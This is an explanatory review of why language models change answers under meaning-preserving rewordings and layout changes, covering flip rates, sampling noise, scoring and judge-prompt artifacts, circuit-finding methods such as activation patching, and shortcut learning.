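# Why language models break under small input changes, and how their internal circuits generalise

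## What is brittle behaviour, and what is a circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It writes by adding one small piece of text at a time. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually with only one wording of each question. A model that solves a school arithmetic problem in which a notebook costs "$5" may get it wrong if only the price is rewritten as "5 dollars", even though the correct answer is the same. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested edits like this one, along with swaps of characters' names, on 677 school maths problems. Three open models (anyone can download their internal numbers) went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs of original and edited problems.

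Researchers call such behaviour brittle. The edit is a meaning-preserving change, which alters the prompt (the text the model receives) but not the correct answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) add in *Brittlebench* that the edit must not remove anything a reader needs to answer. By that standard, a typo can count as meaning-preserving, but a paraphrase that drops a number the reader needs does not.

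A different answer matters because people draw conclusions from test scores. A correct answer to one wording is evidence about that wording, but users of a deployed model will phrase the question in their own ways. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, therefore score each question by its accessibility, the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. A question that a model gets right in six wordings out of ten has an accessibility of 0.6, but an ordinary benchmark records it as a success or a failure, depending on which wording it uses. That result can understate the model's ability as well as overstate it, because some recorded failures are on questions that the model answers correctly in most other wordings.

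### Noise, rewording and unfamiliar input

A wrong answer to the "5 dollars" version doesn't show that the wording caused the error, because the model might also have failed on a second attempt at the "$5" version.

Part of this run-to-run variation is deliberate. A model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. If y_i is the score of token i, its probability is

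p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. A low T piles the probability onto the top-scoring token. At a setting of zero the software simply takes that token every time, so identical prompts ought to produce identical answers. They often don't. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models of that period ten times each on eight tasks at temperature zero, and accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15% between runs. When they ran one of the five, Llama-3-8B, on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the results repeated exactly.

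That points to the serving software. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and this order can change the result because of rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where no single token dominates.

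Sensitivity to a meaning-preserving change is the disagreement that remains after accounting for this sampling noise. Faghih and colleagues measured it by giving four models seven wordings of each question and drawing five answers per wording at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The wording therefore had a real effect, but someone who had tried each wording only once would have attributed the whole 17.2% to it. The gap appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on a benchmark where it gets about 1% of questions right, which leaves little room for correctness to vary.

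A common measure of this sensitivity is the flip rate, the share of question pairs on which a model answers the original correctly and the changed version wrongly. Pairs on which the change turns a wrong answer into a right one do not count as flips. Random variation between runs can inflate the rate, so Romanou and colleagues, who ran each condition once, treat their estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. The inflation is probably modest at temperature zero, since Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs of one wording disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. That is far below the flip rates in *Fragile Reasoning*, though the models and questions were different.

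Brittleness is different from failure on inputs unlike the training data. The training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs that a model trained on, and inputs unlike these are out of distribution. A reworded input may be in or out of distribution. "5 dollars" must occur a vast number of times in any large collection of English web text, so the phrase is not new to a model that fails on it. A puzzle with entirely new rules can be out of distribution without being a rewording of anything.

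For a large model, the label is very hard to establish. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, noted that developers rarely disclose their training text, which can run to trillions of tokens. Two years later, Wan (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, still found training data among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Open training data only partly solves the problem. For *Critical Confabulation* (2025), researchers searched the whole published training set of OLMo-2, a fully open model, for sentences from the documents they planned to use, and found at least 100 matches for 21% of the documents. Such a search can show that a model was trained on a text, but it is harder to show that it was not, because an exact search misses paraphrases. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a search for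 19 test strings in eight large training corpora that found only one of them, but acknowledges that such checks cannot prove a lack of exposure.

*LMD3* (2024) counts a query as in-distribution only if it comes directly from the training corpus. This rule is clear, but it would classify nearly every question people type, even ordinary ones, as out-of-distribution.

One solution is to train a model on text that is fully known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote. They expect the collection to contain no typos, so a misspelt word should be new to the model. The model also reads text one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how the rest of the word is split up. The drawback is that the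 model is much smaller than the commercial models people use. For those, outsiders can usually only guess whether an input is "out of distribution", because they cannot inspect the training text.

### What a transformer computes

All the models named so far are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Before that, software splits the text into tokens, and the split depends on surface details. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, lists capitalization as one of these details, since "Hello" and "hELLo" become different tokens. "$5" and "5 dollars" also become different token sequences. Nothing in the input marks them as the same price, so the model can treat them as the same only if it has learned to.

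Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. No layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back, roughly

h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

where h is the vector at one token position. The running sum is the residual stream. (Real models also rescale the vector before each step.) A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and they are the only parts that connect positions. The MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Since everything ends up in one sum, a head in layer 2 can affect a component in layer 30 directly, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, with no need for the layers between to pass anything along.

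After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written as y_i in the temperature formula.

What the vectors mean along the way is much less clear. A single entry rarely stands for anything recognisable. Many researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of vectors that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as French text or a sum of money. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's vectors out of a few directions drawn from a large stock. For a vector x, the version in Suresh and colleagues computes

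z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each entry of z is either zero or the strength of one feature, and the columns of D are the features' directions. Training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. This requires a large number of available features, such as 65,536 for the 4,096 entries of x in Llama 3.1 8B. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers will learn different features from the same data, so it is safer to treat a feature as a hypothesis about what the model represents than as an established part of the model.

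### How researchers find a circuit

A model's attention heads and MLP layers form the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever a later component takes as input what an earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers traced the early circuits by hand, including the much-studied one GPT-2 uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

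The search starts with a task that the model can already do reliably. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses prompts that place objects in lettered boxes and stop just before naming what one box holds. One prompt might be "Box D has the key and box C has the rose. Box D holds the", which the model should complete with "key". The researcher then pairs each prompt with another that differs only in the detail under study. Here the last sentence could begin with "Box C" instead, which makes "rose" correct. The two prompts line up token by token, so every internal value in one run corresponds to a value in the other.

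*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The researcher first stores all the internal values from a clean run on the original prompt and a corrupt run on its counterpart. In the third run, the researcher replaces one component's value with its value from the other prompt and lets the rest of the computation proceed. For example, the third run might use the "Box C" prompt but take one attention head's output from the "Box D" run. If the answer shifts from "rose" towards "key", that head carries information about which box the question names. This example copies a clean value into a corrupt run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the original answer. Researchers can also put a corrupt value into a clean run to test whether the model needs the component.

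Ablation means removing a component to see how the model behaves without it. Researchers can set the component's contribution to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on another input. The component may never produce zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may do damage because the value is unusual, not because information is missing. A useful component can also look useless under ablation because another one compensates for its removal. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, different kinds of ablation can lead to different circuits for the same model and task.

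A large model has too many edges to test by hand, so researchers use automated methods. Some remove edges one at a time and discard those whose removal changes the output least. Others estimate every edge's effect at once from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each value. In the workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, the researcher averages each edge's score over all the prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target, usually at least 80% faithfulness on prompts not used in the search.

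Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the full model when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

G is the full model, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated, in this case by giving each one its value from the counterpart prompt. The measure m is the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one, averaged over the test prompts. With invented numbers for the box task, let the full model score "key" above "rose" by 4 on average, so m(G) = 4. With every component fed from the "Box C" prompt the preference reverses, and m(empty) = −2. The circuit alone reaches m(C) = 2.5. Then

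f = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

and the circuit recovers three quarters of the distance between the empty model and the full one. The score can leave the range from 0 to 1. Had the circuit reached 5, f would be about 1.17, a sign that some of the discarded components had been pushing against the right answer. At m(C) = −3 it would be about −0.17, worse than no circuit at all.

A score near 1 can overstate how closely a circuit matches the full model. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 8 on one and 0 on the other, the averages are equal and f is 1, but the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. The logit difference also ignores all but two words, so a circuit could rank "key" above "rose" while ranking "lamp" above both. The score also depends heavily on which connections the test leaves on. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections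 of every component in the circuit, including those the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that this rule raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Even a strict test covers only prompts like those used to find the circuit. A separate measurement is needed to test for transfer, which is whether the circuit stays faithful on a different set of prompts, such as the same box questions in the passive voice.

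### Logit lens, steering and probes

Some methods work directly on the residual stream without searching for a circuit. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the vector at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, to show roughly which token scores highest at that depth. Han and colleagues use it to find the first layer at which the highest-scoring token differs between a question and its reworded version.

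Steering adds a direction to the residual stream, or removes one, while the model runs, to test what that direction causes. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from simple subtraction. For example, Han and colleagues average the difference between a model's vectors on original and reworded prompts, then add it back to try to correct wrong answers.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as patching or steering.

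## How much do answers change when only the wording or layout changes?

### Spread and flip rate

Researchers usually express the effect of a meaning-preserving change in one of two ways, and a model can look stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Spread is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy on one task across equivalent prompt formats. If a_1 to a_K are its accuracies under K formats, then

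spread = max(a_1, …, a_K) − min(a_1, …, a_K)

The flip rate instead works question by question, counting only changes from right to wrong, as a share of all the pairs.

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions twice. Format A labels the options with letters and format B labels them with numbers. The invented results are:

| | Right in format B | Wrong in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in format A | 65 | 15 |
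| Wrong in format A | 15 | 5 |

Accuracy is 80% in both formats, so the spread is zero. Yet the flip rate from A to B is 15%, and 30 of the 100 questions change from right to wrong or the reverse. The losses and gains cancel, because

accuracy(A) − accuracy(B) = flip rate(A to B) − flip rate(B to A)

A developer who wants to rank models may care only about the left-hand side, but someone who asks one question and acts on the answer could be affected by a flip. Comparing published figures also requires checking the denominator. Dividing the 15 flips by the 80 questions the model first got right, instead of by all 100, would raise the rate from 15% to 18.75%.

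### Early results

The best-known measurements of spread come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates alternative layouts from a small grammar. A field in a prompt consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar can change the descriptor's capitalisation, the separator, the spacing between fields and the style of list numbering. It never changes the words, so it is hard to argue that two formats give the model different tasks.

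Sclar and colleagues tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples, which were identical across formats apart from the layout. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon-7B, all open models from 2023. The median spread in accuracy across formats was 7.5 percentage points, and on several tasks the spread exceeded 70. One task was to choose which of four types of stereotype a short passage contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model systematically towards wrong labels.

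There was no good format to recommend. In chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily about a third of the time, as it would if the formats were shuffled at random. A format that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. Changing the format could also reverse which model did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

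One weakness of spread as a statistic is that it can only grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. They therefore also searched 320 formats per task on two larger models, spending half the effort looking for the best format and half looking for the worst. GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 87.6. The two models can't be ranked fairly on these results, because the researchers had to score GPT-3.5 by matching its written answer, while for LLaMA-2-70B they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers.

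They also used a probe to read LLaMA-2-7B's last-layer vector at the end of the prompt. The probe identified which of ten formats the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks they analysed, so the layout was still easy to detect just before the model answered. How clearly the formats separated correlated moderately with the spread in the model's accuracy (0.42 with one solved example).

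In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) kept the layout of school maths problems fixed and changed the names and numbers. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, into templates and filled each one 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions that required the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, most of them open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between its best and worst test sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15.

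Chance alone could produce ranges that wide. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, independently of the others. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the gap between its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would average about 18 points. The ranges do show that a model that solves a problem once may fail the same problem with other names and numbers, but they don't show that any particular name or number caused the failure.

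The averages are better evidence. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than the centre of their scores on the rewritten ones, often by more than a standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the originals may have leaked into the training data. The 25 results aren't independent, since unusually easy numbers in the original questions would have helped every model. The drop also varied between models and was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

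Some of these edits, such as changing a name, preserve a problem's meaning, but others, such as changing a number, usually change the correct answer. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only names, accuracy still varied between sets, but the average stayed close to the original score. Changing numbers lowered the average and widened the variation, and adding clauses that required more steps had both effects again. Much of the main decline in *GSM-Symbolic* is therefore a failure to apply a method to new values or longer problems.

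Their most quoted result comes from adding a sentence that looks relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added text says that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Both Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five. With such sentences added, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and accuracy also fell clearly for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt did not fix this for the models that had done best on the ordinary questions. The added sentence fits a broad definition of a meaning-preserving change because the correct answer stays the same. But it also gives the model new information to assess, so it tests something other than sensitivity to wording.

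Name changes can still flip answers, and they were among the edits behind the high flip rates that Han and colleagues measured in 2026. Those rates are compatible with the stable averages in *GSM-Symbolic*, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

### Is the scoring at fault?

All of these figures depend on a program that decides whether an answer is correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such programs produce much of the reported sensitivity. Suppose a prompt tells the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option B". A common scoring method ignores the reply and compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. But a model that follows the instruction will start with "I", so the method compares four tokens that are unlikely to come next. Other common methods search the reply for an expected string or count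 the words it shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years", counting shared words gives "Fifty years" only half marks. With any of these methods, a new template can change the score even when the model's choice stays the same.

To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models twelve templates on each of six benchmarks. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and again with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a judge. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, its average was about 90% and the standard deviation half a point. (The paper's text also gives the range under the judge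 as 0.17, which is arithmetically impossible for twelve scores with that standard deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

Rankings settled down as well. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares two orderings of the same models and equals 1 when they are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, swapping two neighbours takes ρ from 1 to 0.8. On ARC-Challenge the average ρ between templates, for the four open models, rose from 0.30 under automatic scoring to 0.92 under the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper also reports 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, and a group of models with larger differences in ability is easier to keep in order.

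Two further checks support the argument. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the automatic scorer already used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and its scores were as stable as the judge's. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, using the judge reduced the standard deviation of its scores from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the stability isn't simply due to improvements in newer models.

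FormatSpread offers some evidence that measured sensitivity depends on the scoring method. A single change of layout moved accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time when Sclar and colleagues matched the written answer, and 11% of the time when they compared probabilities. But Hua and colleagues criticise the second method too, so even the lower figure may be inflated. It is unclear by how much, because the two studies differ in setup. *Flaw or Artifact?* covers models trained to follow instructions and reply in sentences. Most of the models in FormatSpread had no such training and were completing a pattern of examples, so the next token was the natural place to look for an answer. Some software also classifies text by comparing label probabilities, and its users would experience the error whatever the model might have written at greater length.

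Even with better scoring, some answers still change with the template. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same correctness under every template, ranging from 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge it was 86%, so one question in seven changed correctness under at least one template. Overall accuracy varied by only about half a point because the changes mostly cancelled out, as in the invented table above. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable for benchmark averages, but harder to accept for individual answers, since 27% of questions changed correctness under at least one template.

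Some of that 27% must be noise. Hua and colleagues always took the most likely token, but they didn't repeat any prompt. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at temperature zero disagreed at rates from 0.2% to 4.9% per pair of runs. If every question varied at the lowest rate, about 1% of questions would show at least one disagreement over twelve runs. At the highest rate, about 26% would, so noise alone could produce nearly all of the 27%. GPQA's 48% is harder to explain this way, although a small model probably guesses on many of those questions, and guesses change easily. On MATH, the templates also came with different solved examples, so the changes there can't be attributed to wording alone.

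### When the judge's own prompt changes

A language model that scores answers also works from a prompt, and Hua and colleagues did not test different wordings of their judge's prompt. They did show that the judge agreed closely with human annotators and that replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results. However, their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a given answer.

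Subasic, Levert and colleagues at the freelancing company Upwork (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on a wider range of tasks, from checking answers against a reference to rating a dialogue from 1 to 10. They wrote four rewordings of each judge prompt with the help of a language model and had people review them. The five judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

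They report agreement mainly as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching judgments and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two judges who each answer "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5.

Subasic and colleagues also ran identical prompts five times, which let them separate the effect of rewording from noise. At a temperature close to zero, repeated runs of one prompt reached a κ of 0.89. Agreement across rewordings was far lower, at 0.24 according to the paper's text, though the values it lists by model and task average 0.40. Ten human annotators who rated items under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. At a temperature of 0.7, however, the judges' agreement on one unchanged prompt was only 0.39. A judge that runs with ordinary randomness may therefore be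 about as inconsistent on an unchanged prompt as a near-deterministic judge is across rewordings.

Agreement varied a good deal by task. Kappa averaged 0.69 when judges checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, but 0.28 when they gave ratings from 1 to 10. Part of the gap comes from the statistic, since the standard version of kappa for several raters counts a 7 and an 8 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 10. Kimi-K2.5 reached 0.90 on the evidence task, as high as the repeat-run baseline.

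Low agreement on individual items did not always change how models ranked. Subasic and colleagues had judges compare four models under each of the five wordings. For 1-to-10 ratings of everyday dialogue, the order never changed. For the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark, models changed rank in 43.3% of prompt comparisons, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Yet the correctness judgments were more consistent on individual items than the dialogue ratings. A likely reason is that rankings also depend on how far apart the models are. If four models answer nearly equally well, a few changed judgments can reorder them.

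Some of the reworded prompts may not have meant quite the same thing as the originals. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", so a convoluted reply could pass the first test and fail the second. Annotators gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which is high but leaves room for real differences in meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) illustrates this with "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which are paraphrases only if the club isn't, say, a sports club. Some apparent brittleness may therefore be a correct response to a change in meaning. But differences in meaning can explain only part of the brittleness, because people who followed the same rewordings agreed far more than the models did.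 Among the judge prompts, pairs with more similar meanings, as measured by software, also did not produce more similar judgments.

### Newer and larger models

Much of this evidence concerns models that are small or one to three years old. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tests ten models, including the current flagships GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It asks each model to describe a creature from another planet. Three judge models then count how many of ten biological features, such as symmetry or means of movement, differ from what is typical on Earth. To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers compared their standard prompt with five rewordings and collected ten descriptions per model for each.

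The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97. The median was 0.75, which with ten models means that a typical model moves about two places. The top and bottom of the ranking changed less than the middle. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, came last under five of the six wordings, and the open model Ministral 3 14B came first under four.

The scores also changed with the wording. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.13 departures when asked to think of a creature and describe "what it looks like and how it lives", and 5.07 when asked to imagine a living being that "evolved" on another planet. Averages over ten descriptions are rough, and Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen warn that sampling noise may have lowered the correlations, but noise can't easily explain Astra's gap. Its descriptions under the standard prompt had a standard deviation of about one point. If they vary as much under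 the other wordings, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.47, and the gap is about six times that.

But this sensitivity differs from getting a maths problem wrong, because an open-ended request has no correct answer. The word "evolved" may reasonably prompt a writer to think about biology, and a description that covers more biology has more chances to score. The result shows that frontier models respond strongly to such cues and that a ranking from one creative prompt is fragile, but it provides little evidence about how often these models get a factual question wrong after a rewording.

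Reasoning models are also difficult to test because, as Subasic and colleagues point out, their hidden working can vary in ways that the temperature setting doesn't control. A researcher therefore can't set the temperature to zero and attribute the remaining differences to the prompt. The same paper compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, but it measures how far the two judges agree with each other, so GPT-5.1's own sensitivity to rewording remains unknown.

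For the effect of size, a useful comparison comes from a neighbouring problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the start of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They compared a correct start with a damaged one, using 100 problems for each kind of damage. Most of the damage isn't meaning-preserving. One kind inserts a false sum, such as 42 + 14 = 54. Another converts a correct intermediate result into a different unit, for example 180 minutes into 10,800 seconds, which comes closer to a pure change of expression. Accuracy with the correct and then the damaged start was as follows:

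| Model | False sum | Changed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 83% → 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 85% → 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 87% → 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 97% → 77% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% → 96% | 100% → 93% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 100% → 98% |

Larger models handle false sums much better. GPT-4o-mini carried the 54 forward from the sum above and got the final answer wrong. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a typo and recalculated. Aravindan and Kejriwal define robustness as accuracy with the damaged start divided by accuracy with the correct one. With each tenfold increase in parameters, robustness rises by about 0.19 for false sums but only 0.065 for changed units. These figures rest partly on estimated model sizes, because developers of closed models don't publish them. When only the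 unit changed, GPT 5.2 still lost eight points and Qwen3 235B lost seven.

Scoring may again account for some of the loss in the strongest models. Many of the questions are like "How long will it take?" and don't name a unit, and Aravindan and Kejriwal caution that an answer in seconds may then be hard to mark wrong.

The other kinds of damage did little harm to large models, and size made little difference because there was little room for improvement. Irrelevant remarks scattered through the solution lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. This is consistent with the kiwi problem, because the padded text still contained the complete correct solution. False claims attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by 2.8 points on average, but by 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. One such claim led Ministral 8B to reinterpret the question, although the model never adopted the false equation.

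Larger models, then, are much better at detecting errors in their input, but there is weaker evidence that size helps when a change preserves the meaning and so introduces no error. In FormatSpread, LLaMA-2-70B was still sensitive to layout, as the 7B model was. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite tests by Bogavelli and colleagues on business tasks, in which smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones across formats and word orders.

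### Separating the causes, and averaging over prompts

A design that separates the causes needs several wordings of each question, several runs of each wording, and a scorer whose errors someone has checked. Repeated runs isolate noise. Let a model answer a question correctly with probability p_1 under one wording and p_2 under another. Two answers to different wordings disagree in correctness with probability p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1). Two answers to the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

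(p_1 − p_2)²

The excess disagreement is thus the squared difference between the two success rates, with the noise removed. Faghih and colleagues found 17.2% and 6.6% with Qwen-3 8B, so the excess is 0.106, and its square root is about 0.33. A question that the model answers correctly 80% of the time in one wording and 47% in another would produce this excess. The success rate probably changes by less than that for most questions and by much more for a few, because squaring gives large differences extra weight.

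Scoring error needs a separate check because repeated runs repeat the scorer's mistakes. The simplest check is to save the model's answers and score the same text by a second method, with people reviewing a sample, as Hua and colleagues did. If the spread in scores disappears under the second method, the first scorer caused it. When a language model does the scoring, *Prompt Lottery* implies that the scorer's instructions need rewording too. People should also attempt the task under each wording, because if their answers also change, the new wording has probably changed the question.

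Averaging over prompts reduces the influence of any one wording on a score. Let τ² be the variance of a question's success rate across wordings, and let v be the variance that chance adds to a single answer. With n answers spread evenly over K wordings, the squared error in estimating the question's average success rate is roughly

τ² / K + v / n

Repeating one prompt shrinks only the second term. The Qwen figures above imply a τ² of about 0.053 and a v of about 0.033. Five answers to one wording then give a typical error of 0.24, while one answer to each of five wordings gives 0.13 for the same amount of computing. Testing more questions also helps when a change of wording raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others, as seems to happen in *Flaw or Artifact?*. When a format lowers accuracy on nearly every question, as the colons did in FormatSpread, only testing more formats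 helps.

Averaging a judge model's scores over several wordings of the prompt brought them closer to human ratings. On three datasets with public human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 for the standard prompt alone and 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of five wordings. Accepting a verdict only when more than half of the wordings produced it gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. But outside the yes-or-no tasks, no verdict had a majority on about 41% of items, so this rule partly selects easier items. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare five wordings with five runs of one prompt, so some of the improvement may come from judging each item five times.

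The obvious drawback is the number of calls. Subasic and colleagues cut the average from five per item to about two by training a small classifier to predict which judgments need a second check, but the shortened procedure matched the full procedure's decision only 86% of the time.

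## Why does training tie behaviour to surface form?

Averaging over wordings makes a score more reliable, but it doesn't explain why a model that can solve a problem fails when someone rewords it. A common explanation is that many rules fit any finite set of examples equally well, and training settles on one that is easy to learn or that suits the most frequent examples. These rules give different answers only on inputs outside the examples, so a model whose rule depends on wording or layout looks competent until the wording or layout changes.

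### Many rules fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once position no longer matched shape. It had learned to sort the pictures by position, which worked as well as shape in training. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

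Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on the training data and on fresh data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically. An overfitted rule fails even on fresh data from the same distribution, so an ordinary test exposes it. Most benchmarks can't expose a shortcut, because their test questions come from the same source as the training questions. One of their language examples is BERT, a 2018 transformer, which beat chance on a dataset of arguments by detecting the word "not".

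D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the same problem from the side of the training process. Let the risk of a rule f be its average loss on the training distribution P:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Training is underspecified when many different rules achieve close to the lowest possible risk R. Developers train and test on R alone, so neither training nor testing can distinguish rules that will hold up on other kinds of input from those that won't.

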